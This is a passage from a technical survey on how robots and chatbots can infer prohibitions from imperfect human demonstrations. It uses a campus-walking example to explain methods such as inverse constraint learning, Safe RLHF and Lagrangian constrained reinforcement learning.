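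Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is justified if the demonstrator is perfect and the model and V̂ are exact. If a higher-scoring version broke no rule, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued as well as possible and earned more than she did, so she would not be perfect. The proof requires the best permitted behaviour overall, not just behaviour that no small change could improve, and the newcomer's route is far from the best.

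The researchers do not expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they checked the generated shortcuts against the true limits of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the shortcuts contained a real violation, depending on the robot. Some violations took time to develop. For a two-legged robot with a limit on its position, none of the shortcuts broke that limit at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step.

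The shortcuts alone were not enough. When the researchers trained the network only on them, it rejected every step in a large set of test recordings, and the robots' rewards collapsed on all five tasks. Forbidding everything unseen fails in the same way. The complete method also applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrations. Those conditions alone usually made the network too permissive. With both, the share of steps it allowed differed from the correct share by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the shortcuts alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

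In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues scored each predicted forbidden region by dividing its overlap with the true region by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.707, while two earlier methods, ICSDICE and SMODICE, averaged 0.425 and 0.379. The earlier methods had also received recordings that could contain violations. A robot that planned its route with the new method's map spent between 4% and 9% of its time on forbidden ground, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of that time was due to poor steering, since even a planner with the true map clipped corners in three of the mazes.

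The five simulated robots gave a harder test, because their limits involved speeds and joint angles as well as positions:

| Robot | Hidden limit on | Violations per 1,000 steps, ICSDICE | Violations per 1,000 steps, Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Two-legged runner | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
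| Two-legged walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%. On the second and third tasks the robots also earned more reward than with ICSDICE, while on the others they earned somewhat less reward but were safer. The improvements are large, but a robot that breaks a rule 15 or 70 times in 1,000 steps is not yet obeying it.

The results also depend on correctly specifying what the demonstrators want. When the researchers replaced the known reward with one that a network had learned to predict, violations rose on all five tasks, from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps in one case. Violations fell again when the learned reward was made to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value, but they stayed above the original level on three tasks, and this remedy requires knowing the true reward.

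Poor demonstrations also appear to reduce accuracy. In a simpler test, the learner knew the form of the limit and had to find only one number, which was −3 for two of the robots. It estimated −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other. The second robot's demonstration satisfied the KKT conditions less well, so the learner was in effect learning from a less skilled demonstrator.

### An unbroken vase

A robot can sometimes learn what people avoid from the state of a place, without any demonstration. If people have walked across a campus for years and the robot finds no worn track between the gate and the library, it can infer that they keep off the grass. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 73% of walkers would cross the lawn if no rule stopped them, and that each crossing has a 1% chance of leaving a lasting mark. Without a rule, the chance that the grass would still be unmarked after 1,000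 trips is about one in 1,500.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed this idea with the example of a vase. A woman called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. She has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been taking care. The method considers every past that could have led to the present state s₀:

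$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

Here θ is a set of weights that describes what Alice cares about, and p(τ | θ) is the probability of a particular past τ given those weights. The method searches for the weights that make the present state most probable. An intact vase is much more likely if Alice dislikes broken vases, so "broken vase" gets a negative weight. She would probably have walked over the carpets whether she liked them or not, so they get only a small weight.

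Simpler safeguards penalise the robot for changing things, but they do not distinguish changes people want from changes they don't. The researchers tested this with a toy train that stops unless someone replaces its battery. The room used to contain two spare batteries and now contains one, and the train is still running. Their method inferred from this that using a battery was acceptable, and the robot kept the train going without being told to. Under two methods that penalised change, the robot let the train stop. In another room, the robot using one of those methods immediately broke a moving train, because a broken train stays where it is.

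The learner still has to predict how people would have behaved without the rule. People wandering at random could have trampled the grass or knocked over the vase, so finding both intact is some evidence of care even if the people were clumsy. But if the learner attributes all their behaviour to chance, the intact vase teaches it nothing about what they wanted. The learner also needs to know how the world works, such as that vases break and do not mend themselves. Shah and colleagues gave their learner this knowledge, along with a hand-written list of features. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, uses learned features to extend the method beyond grids small enough for a program to consider every possible past.

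The result is a set of reward weights rather than a prohibition. The researchers added these weights to the reward for the robot's own task and had to tune the balance between the two.

The method also failed when the vase stood far from Alice's usual route. She would not have broken it even if she had disliked it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot gave the vase a weight close to zero and broke it on the way to the door. This happened because the robot was given Alice's starting point. If it had considered every possible starting point, some of the possible routes would have led past the vase, and finding it intact would again have counted as evidence.

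## Cannot or must not: how low skill distorts inferred prohibitions

A robot that mistakes the newcomer for a skilled walker will treat the paved path as forbidden and refuse to use it, even though she hasn't used it only because she has never found it.

People leave an action undone for at least four reasons:

| Reason | On the campus | What would change the behaviour | Should the robot avoid it too? |
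|---|---|---|---|
| It is forbidden | The librarian walks round the lawn | Lifting the rule | Yes |
| It is impossible for them | A man in a wheelchair goes round a flight of steps | Different equipment | Only if the robot has the same limit |
| They don't know about it | The newcomer never finds the paved path | Showing her the path | No |
| They make a mistake | A lecturer, deep in thought, walks past the turning | Another try | No |

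If the robot mistakes ignorance for a rule, it becomes slow and overcautious. If it assumes the newcomer avoided the lawn only because she didn't know the route, it may cross the lawn when that is forbidden. Both reasons can also apply at once. If the newcomer knows that the lawn is forbidden but doesn't know that it leads to the library, she would have stayed off it even without the rule.

### A speed limit and a weak engine

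Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as behaviour that is either prohibited or infeasible, and they illustrate both with a car. Their general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never goes above 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. The method treats the two limits alike, since exceeding either one has a probability of zero.

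The difference matters when someone applies the constraints to another car, but not when predicting what this car will do. A car with a stronger engine should still stay below 100 km/h, but it could safely accelerate at 6 m/s² to join a motorway. If its designers treat both limits as rules, the new car wastes its better engine, and if they treat both as facts about the old car, the new one breaks the speed limit. Recordings of a second, more powerful car would help tell the two kinds of limit apart, because its acceleration would exceed the old limit while its speed would not.

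### How skill changes the odds

Suppose three people walk from the main gate to the library, and all take the paved path. The lawn would have saved each of them 2 minutes. If the lawn is forbidden and they keep the rule, they are certain to take the path. If it is allowed, the Boltzmann model gives each of them a probability of 1/(1 + e^{2β}) of taking the path anyway. Their walks therefore multiply the odds that the lawn is forbidden by

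$$\left(1+e^{2\beta}\right)^{3}$$

| Demonstrators | Chance that one takes the path if the lawn is allowed | Factor by which three walks raise the odds of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.8% | 172,000 |
| β = 1 | 12% | 590 |
| β = 0.5 | 27% | 51 |
| β = 0.1 | 45% | 11 |
| β = 0 (random choice) | 50% | 8 |
| Unaware of the shortcut | 100% | 1 |

If the robot starts with a 10% belief that the lawn is forbidden, observing three people with β = 2 raises this to 99.995%. Observing three people with β = 0.1 raises it to 55%, and observing three who didn't know about the shortcut leaves it at 10%.

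Lowering β does not account for ignorance. Even if β is so low that people choose at random, the model assumes they know both routes and would cross the lawn half the time if it were allowed, so taking the path still counts as some evidence of a rule against crossing. Someone who doesn't know that the lawn leads to the library takes the path whether or not there is a rule, so their choice is not evidence of one.

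A learner that assumes β = 2 while watching people whose β is really 0.1 will be far too confident. On a campus where everyone may cross the lawn, three such people would all take the path 9% of the time. Each time, the learner would become almost certain that crossing is prohibited, because if β were 2 and crossing were allowed, all three would take the path only once in 172,000 cases. Sixteen people with β = 0.1 would all have to take the path to provide as much evidence as three with β = 2.

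Larger mistakes produce stronger evidence for false prohibitions. The newcomer's 20-minute walk is 8 minutes longer than the paved path. With β = 2, the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 8.9 million to her choosing the longer walk if the paved path were open. A single walk by the newcomer would therefore be stronger evidence against the paved path than three walks by skilled people are against the lawn.

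More demonstrators may not help if they share the same gap in their knowledge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hedge hides the lawn from everyone at the gate. Seeing people take the path can then raise the odds of a rule by at most a factor of ten, no matter how many people take it, because if the hedge hides the lawn, they would all take the path even without a rule.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

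Perhaps the learner could work out people's skill and their rules together, by watching them for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible for rewards unless the learner makes further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors:

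$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy π and any reward R, π can be explained by a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The same construction works for prohibitions, because a planner can also produce π whatever is prohibited. Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem, since the proof already assumes that the learner knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In the newcomer's case, these are:

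- She wants nothing and walks the way she does regardless.
- She wants to take exactly the steps she takes, wrong turns included, and plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly the steps she takes, and plans as badly as possible.

A programmer could write any of these by adding a few lines to a program that reproduces her behaviour. A sensible explanation would say that she wants to reach the library and keeps the rules but has a poor sense of direction. It also has to reproduce her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations are much longer, because they must describe each human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have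 to include such differences.

They offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program that produces human behaviour may well work by pursuing goals with limited skill, in which case the sensible explanation could be slightly shorter than the absurd ones. A slight advantage can be enough, because if each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, a 20-bit advantage favours the sensible explanation by about a million to one. The argument may also prove too much, since similar reasoning seems to imply that physicists cannot separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions.

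Even if the conjecture is wrong, no general method can find the shortest program for a person's behaviour, so a parcel robot's designers still have to tell it something about the people it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree with each other. They conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

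Their poker example suggests what extra evidence would help. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely combination can beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want to win money and be relying on her cards, or she may want Bob to win and be relying on his confidence. Knowing how she reached her decision would show which, and so would watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. In the campus example, this would mean giving the newcomer a map and recording her again.

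### Learning how people go wrong

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data using a modest assumption. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were perfect. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by small rewards nearby, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrators' planning, and the researchers then looked for the rewards that would make the network behave like the demonstrators.

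One version of the method began with training on demonstrators whose rewards were known. Another began with a network trained to plan perfectly, which was then adjusted to fit the demonstrators. For comparison, the researchers also tried networks that modeled every demonstrator as perfect or every demonstrator as noisy. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

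| Actual demonstrator | Assumed perfect | Assumed noisy | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting from perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

When the researchers dropped both assumptions, the average fell to 2.6%, about the same as guessing the rewards at random. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof predicts this failure.

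Overestimating skill did much more harm than underestimating it. Treating a noisy demonstrator as perfect reduced the result from 90.7% to 8.5%, while the opposite mistake reduced it only from 87.3% to 73.9%. Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they varied the assumed β. These experiments tested reward inference, but constraint inference relies on the same assumption about skill, so the advice to assume a low β when in doubt should apply there too.

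Learning the biases introduced error because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. With perfect demonstrators, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned ones scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and that designers would need to combine data with what psychologists know about human error.

In a later interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah explained that a learner that assumes all mistakes are noise has to conclude that a person who makes the same mistake every time wanted to make it, since noise would not push someone the same way every time. In constraint inference, the corresponding error is to conclude that whatever the person always misses must be forbidden. Filan objected that many human errors come from false beliefs about the world, and Shah agreed that the study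 had not modelled people who, like the newcomer, misunderstand their surroundings.

A known bias can sometimes make a person's behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a rational person who avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so her behaviour reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk to reach the larger reward, which shows which one she prefers. Known biases could similarly help a learner infer prohibitions. A cautious person avoids an icy lawn whether or not there is a rule against walking on it. If someone who never worries about ice also walks round the lawn, that is better evidence of a rule, but the learner would need to know in advance that she ignores ice.

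### Leaving a margin for clumsiness

A simpler remedy is to set a limit on how far the demonstrators may fall short. Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted one. If the demonstration's cost is c, any route that costs less than

$$\frac{c}{1+\delta}$$

is cheaper than the best permitted route and must therefore break a rule. The algorithm draws no firm conclusion from routes that cost more than this.

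The newcomer's walk takes 20 minutes and the best permitted route takes 12, so δ has to be at least 0.67. At that value, the threshold is 12 minutes, so the robot forbids the lawn, which takes 10 minutes, but not the paved path. At δ = 1, the threshold drops to 10 minutes and the robot learns nothing about the lawn. At δ = 0.1, which would suit a good walker, the threshold is about 18 minutes and the robot wrongly forbids the paved path. So the method can learn the right rule from a very poor demonstration, but only if δ is at least 0.67 and less than 1.

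Chou and colleagues tested a softer version with people in a driving simulator. The drivers had to steer round an orange box and pass between some trees. The researchers treated any route that cost less than 90% of the driver's own as certainly unsafe. For a route with a cost c′ between 90% and 100% of the driver's cost c, they set the probability that it was unsafe at

$$1-\frac{c'-0.9c}{0.1c}$$

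A route that cost 95% as much as the driver's therefore had a 50% chance of being unsafe. The algorithm still located the forbidden area, but with a larger error than in any of the researchers' other experiments. They had expected this because the method sometimes mislabels safe routes as unsafe and vice versa.

Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, allow for imperfection without setting a bound. Instead of requiring the KKT conditions to hold exactly, they look for the boundary g that brings the demonstrations closest to meeting them. In the notation used earlier, the quantity to minimise, added up over all the steps, is

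$$\|\nabla r-\lambda\nabla g\|^{2}+(\lambda g)^{2}$$

with λ at least zero and every demonstrated step on the permitted side of the boundary. They tested this on a simulated robot arm whose actual movements strayed from the optimal ones that the researchers had planned. The inferred boundaries remained accurate, even though the demonstrations no longer met the conditions.

The arm made small deviations from a good plan, whereas the newcomer's plan is itself wrong. If she makes the same detour every day, this method could wrongly place the boundary of a forbidden area along it. The part of the error that no boundary can explain was larger for the imperfect demonstrations than for the optimal ones, so designers may be able to use it to find demonstrators who are less skilled than the method assumes.

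### The same place without the rule

The most direct way to separate a prohibition from a lack of skill is to watch people where the prohibition doesn't apply. Suppose the university opens the lawn to everyone for a week, and the newcomer crosses it on 7 of her 10 trips. The next week the rule is back, and she never crosses the lawn in 10 trips. Without a rule, the chance of this would be about 0.3¹⁰, or one in 170,000. If she had crossed the lawn on only 5% of her trips in the open week, ten trips without a crossing would raise the odds of a rule by a factor of only 1.7.

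This calculation doesn't need a value for β or a theory of why she gets lost. Her poor sense of direction, bad knee and ignorance of half the campus affect both weeks equally, so they cancel out.

To test this approach with people, Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing an empty floor and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how the walkers valued distance. The result was a *baseline model* of how people walk when nothing is in the way. They then placed an obstacle on the floor and recorded 16 volunteers walking from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The algorithm divided the floor into one-foot squares and searched for those that people avoided more than the baseline model predicted.

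The method found an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every square the obstacle covered, but it marked enough to make walking through the others unlikely. It also marked three squares outside the obstacle, so even with a good baseline it mistook some ordinary variation in how people walk for a constraint. A more sensitive setting might have found the rest of the obstacle, but at the risk of adding more false constraints.

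Comparison with a baseline shows that something changed, but not whether it was a new rule or a new obstacle. The obstacle on the floor was a physical object, but the algorithm would have produced much the same map if the researchers had marked the area with tape and told people not to step inside it. Researchers can isolate a prohibition only if the rule is the only difference between the two recordings. People also need to know when the rule is lifted, or they will keep following it out of habit and the comparison will miss a real prohibition.

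Many important rules are too dangerous to lift for an experiment, such as a hospital's ban on operating on the wrong patient. Researchers can remove such a rule safely in a simulator, but people may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake.

### Comparing people and changing the task

If people avoid a route only because they lack skill, more skilled demonstrators should use it. On the campus, newcomers use neither the paved path nor the lawn, while people who have worked there for years use the path but still avoid the lawn. Comparing the two groups indicates that the path is allowed and makes it more likely that the lawn is prohibited. This reasoning fails for things no human can do, because skilled people don't do them either. It also fails if experienced people have become careless about the rules or have permissions that beginners lack.

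Demonstrators can also avoid something because they dislike it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tested this on a small grid with two kinds of simulated traveller, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, neither of which could enter water. The algorithm sorted a shuffled mixture of their routes into groups, then inferred each group's preferences and the constraints they shared. It identified the water as forbidden, but in the illustrated example it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller had gone there. The method tended to mistake disliked squares for forbidden ones when the threshold for adding constraints was low, and to miss real constraints when it was high.

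Over 50 runs, the algorithm found 95% of the forbidden squares, and 87% of the squares it marked as forbidden really were. When the researchers made it treat all the travellers as a single group, these figures were 94% and 86%, so sorting the travellers into groups made little difference. In a separate comparison, the algorithm's error was about a ninth that of a 2021 method by McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, which takes the reward as given. Most of that advantage probably came from learning what the travellers wanted, because the single-group version did nearly as well as the full one.

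These travellers differed in their tastes but not in their skill, so the results don't show how errors grow as skill falls. On the campus, the chance that three people all avoid an allowed lawn is 1.9% at β = 0.5, more than 3,000 times what it is at β = 2. Real errors could be larger, since this calculation leaves out ignorance and bad habits.

Designers can also get strong evidence about a task's rules from people who are unskilled at the whole task, by having them demonstrate a part of it that they can do well. The newcomer is bad at finding her way across the campus, but if she stands at the edge of the lawn and can see the library door across it, she knows the shortcut exists and can judge that it is quicker. If her β for this simple choice is 2, each walk round the lawn multiplies the odds of a rule against crossing it by 56. Her wandering from the main gate provides almost no such evidence.

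This doesn't work for every prohibition. Nobody can make the choice between two surgical cuts easy for a layperson, because seeing which cut is quicker takes a surgeon's knowledge.

### Asking

The robot could also ask the newcomer why she didn't cross the lawn. Her answer can distinguish all four reasons, and she can give it without knowing the way to the library. If people report a real rule 90% of the time and wrongly report a nonexistent one 5% of the time, a single report of a rule raises the odds that it exists by a factor of 18, which is more than three walks by people with β = 0.1 would raise them.

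In his interview with Filan, Shah described an AI system that works in a similar way. Given a task such as designing a city, it would read about the subject, study what earlier planners had done, survey the future residents and regularly check its plans with the person in charge. He thought inferring goals from watching people do the task would make up well under a fifth of this work.

People's answers can be wrong in ways that repeated questions won't correct. Someone who has always turned left at the fountain may say that people are supposed to go that way, and a group of newcomers may all have heard the same false rumour about the paved path. People would also tire of being asked about every untaken route. The robot should ask only about routes that would help it and whose status is unclear from its recordings. In the newcomer's case, it should ask about the paved path as well as the lawn,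 since a wrong guess about the path would add several minutes to every trip the robot makes.

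## Taking the limits from people and the skill from elsewhere

The newcomer can teach the robot to keep off the lawn, but not to reach the library in 12 minutes. The robot can learn to do that by practising against a clock, as it did when all she did was block its forbidden moves.

Designs of this kind use two signals. The learner estimates a cost function ĉ from people, using blocked actions, rejected answers, deliberate displays or direct questions. It takes the reward r from a source with more skill, such as a score, a simulator, recordings of experts or a program that checks answers. It then looks for the policy that solves

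$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c]\le d$$

This is the constrained Markov decision process again, with a learned cost instead of one that designers wrote by hand.

### A price that rises until the violations stop

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number and has no place for a separate limit. The usual solution is the *Lagrangian*, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes out for language models. In the notation used here, the problem becomes

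$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c]-d\big)$$

The *multiplier* λ acts as a price for each unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. First the learner improves its policy at the current price, and then the algorithm changes the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c]-d)\big)$$

The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, and η sets how fast. Suppose η is 0.8, d is zero, and the robot finds its best route in every round:

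| Round | Price λ | Lawn, with the price added | Paved path | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | Lawn |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10.8 | 12 | Lawn |
| 3 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 12 | Lawn |
| 4 and later | 2.4 | 12.4 | 12 | Path |

With d = 0.1, each round on the lawn would raise the penalty by 0.72 and each round on the path would lower it by 0.08. In the long run, the robot would spend nine rounds on the path for every one on the lawn, which is exactly what the limit allows.

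The designers did not have to guess the price. If they add task and rule into one score, they do. Suppose each delivered parcel earns one point and breaking the rule loses three:

$$\text{keep the rule: } 4-3\times 0=4$$
$$\text{break the rule: } 8-3\times 1=5$$

The robot breaks the rule because four extra parcels are worth more than the penalty. Under a constraint with d = 0, it could not break the rule however many parcels it would gain.

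For any fixed λ, though, the Lagrangian is also a single score, with λ as the weight. In the table, λ stopped at 2.4, just above what the robot gained from a crossing during training. If the robot kept that λ when roadworks lengthened the path, it would cross the lawn again, as it would with any small fixed penalty. To preserve the prohibition when conditions change, the designers have to keep the constraint and let λ adjust again, or block forbidden actions directly.

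If people's objections leave the safe set empty, no policy meets the limit and the penalty weight λ rises without end. A λ that keeps rising may therefore mean that the learned prohibitions are too broad.

### Useless or unacceptable

People who train an agent by praising and scolding it may scold it because an action was ineffective or because it was unacceptable. TAMER, an earlier framework for learning from human feedback, treated all feedback as being about effectiveness. In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019) proposed a second feedback channel for actions that are unacceptable no matter how effective they are.

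The agent learns a model of each kind of feedback. H_e(s, a) is a number for how effective the action is, and H_s(s, a) is 1 if the action is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The agent passes the most effective action to a "social filter". If the filter rejects it, the agent tries the next best, so that in the end it takes

$$a=\arg\max_{a:\ H_s(s,a)=1} H_e(s,a)$$

A robot in a queue might rate pushing to the front as the most effective action, but the filter would reject it and the robot would wait its turn. No value of H_e can get a prohibited action past the filter. However, the protection is only as good as the learned H_s, and Alkoby and colleagues published the design without experiments.

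In their design, the same person gives both kinds of feedback. They also assume that people judge an action by its long-term effects, so the algorithm doesn't have to trace later rewards back to that action. The newcomer cannot judge effectiveness that way, but a clock could measure effectiveness while she gives only the other kind of feedback.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) took the social judgement from outside the task, using a text classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text. The task rewards came from three text-based games. In one, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by a short violent route or a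 longer peaceful one. In another, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms and gives up some by stopping to help people.

Two versions of the agent merged the signals by multiplying the game's reward by the classifier's output. A third left the reward unchanged and used the output to re-rank the available actions at each step. The merged versions almost always chose the superhero's peaceful route, while the re-ranking version chose it more than half the time. In the post office, the merged versions hardly ever helped anyone. The re-ranking version helped far more often, but earned only about 40% of the best score. Multiplication probably explains part of why the merged versions rarely helped, because helping earns no points and the product is therefore zero whatever the classifier's output.

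Another fault is that the re-ranking formula can make an action more likely because of disapproval. It multiplies the agent's score for the action by the verdict, and both can be negative. For example, an action with a score of −1 and a verdict of −2 ends up at +2.

The weakest part was the classifier. Its average score for bad behaviour was 0.37 for "go south" but 0.29 for both beating an informant and shooting the robbers. Crowdworkers had written three descriptions of each action, and with one of these sets the superhero mixed peaceful and violent actions. A learner can follow a rule from ordinary life only if it recognises the forbidden act in the new task.

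### Practising only what someone has done

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, take the limits from demonstrations and leave the choice among permitted actions to reinforcement learning. ("Deontic" logic deals with obligation and permission.) If every demonstrator who reached a state took the same action there, their learner treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators took different actions, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any other action as forbidden until someone shows or tells it otherwise.

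The test used a simulated supermarket whose rules included bans on shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit. After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, the learner had only one allowed action in 278 of the 349 squares where it had to choose. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of practice and broke no rules. An ordinary learner, penalized for each violation, needed about 1,500 rounds of practice to do well. On the full shopping trip, such a learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single early round.

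The demonstrators were programs that had already learned to fetch the basket reliably. If the newcomer were the only demonstrator and turned the wrong way at the fountain every day, the learner would treat the wrong turn as required. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their learner classifies as forbidden may only be worse than the one it observed. More demonstrators help if they are bad at different parts of the trip, because the learner can combine the parts that each does well.

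A second algorithm in the same work suits unskilled people better. It compares two shopping trips, finds the places that both shoppers visited, and records what changed from one place to the next. It inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Someone who wanders the aisles for half an hour still pays before leaving, so her trip would support the same rules. But with only two trips to compare, the algorithm could have inferred that shoppers must buy lettuce if both had happened to buy it.

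### Harm and helpfulness in chatbots

Most chatbots learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people only say which answer they prefer overall, their choices reflect both how skillful the answers are and whether they follow the rules, without separating the two.

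Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, was an early attempt to separate limits from skill. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, asked raters which responses they preferred and whether responses broke individual rules, and trained a separate model to predict violations. A rater who cannot tell which of two medical answers is better can still see that one contains an insult.

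Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, turned the rules into a constraint. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Asked how to become a serial killer, a chatbot that gives detailed advice is more helpful than one that refuses, and also more harmful. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm labels trained a cost model C with the loss

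$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term trains the model to tell which answer is more harmful. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so that zero becomes the boundary.

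Crowdworkers seem to have found it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues then used the Lagrangian method to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the method as alternating between updating the chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and updating λ with a subgradient step. After three rounds of collecting labels and training, the share of harmful answers to a set of test prompts, many of them designed to provoke such answers, had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final chatbot much more helpful than the original.

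For comparison, the researchers combined the two models into one score, trying seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer in Safe RLHF to have a cost of zero or less, but they could not enforce this with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, which is a weaker constraint. On the campus, costs were never negative, so an average of zero ruled out even rare violations. In Safe RLHF, safe answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −2 and one at +8 average −1, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

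Safe RLHF separates skill from limits, but it doesn't take the skill from elsewhere, because crowdworkers judged both helpfulness and harmlessness. A designer could replace their helpfulness rankings with expert ratings or a program that checks answers, without changing the cost model that learns the limits.

Later work has mostly changed the form of the constraint or reduced the resources training needs. Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Their version requires high confidence that it does. The difference matters when violations are rare, because a chatbot that breaks a rule in 1% of its answers still has about a 5% chance of giving 300 test answers without a violation.

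*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that training three models (reward, cost and chatbot) takes too many resources, and adapts a less demanding method that learns more directly from preference pairs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot writes. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which should make it harder for very safe answers to offset dangerous ones.

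### Ignoring how the teachers moved

Another way to get more skill than the demonstrators have is to keep their goal and discard their actions. Li and colleagues did this with the robot arm whose operators had to steer it by joystick, one axis at a time. Their learner looks only at the states in the recordings. A state that a demonstrator reached k steps before the goal gets the value

$$\delta^{k}$$

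where δ is slightly below 1, so states nearer the goal are worth more. The robot earns a reward for moving to a state of higher value. If it leaves the demonstrated states during practice and later returns to familiar ones, the algorithm gradually fills in values for the states between. A robot that copied the operators took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object. With the new method, it took 12.

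The operators in these experiments were competent and limited only by the controls, so the results do not show how well the method would work with someone who is lost. The method would, however, discard the newcomer's avoidance of the lawn along with her slowness. Suppose each minute counts as one step, δ is 0.9, and she passed the edge of the lawn 9 minutes before the end of her walk and the library steps 1 minute before the end. These places get values of 0.39 and 0.90. If the robot then happens to cross the grass between them while practising, the algorithm fills in a value of 0.59 for the middle of the lawn, and the robot learns to treat walking on the grass as progress.

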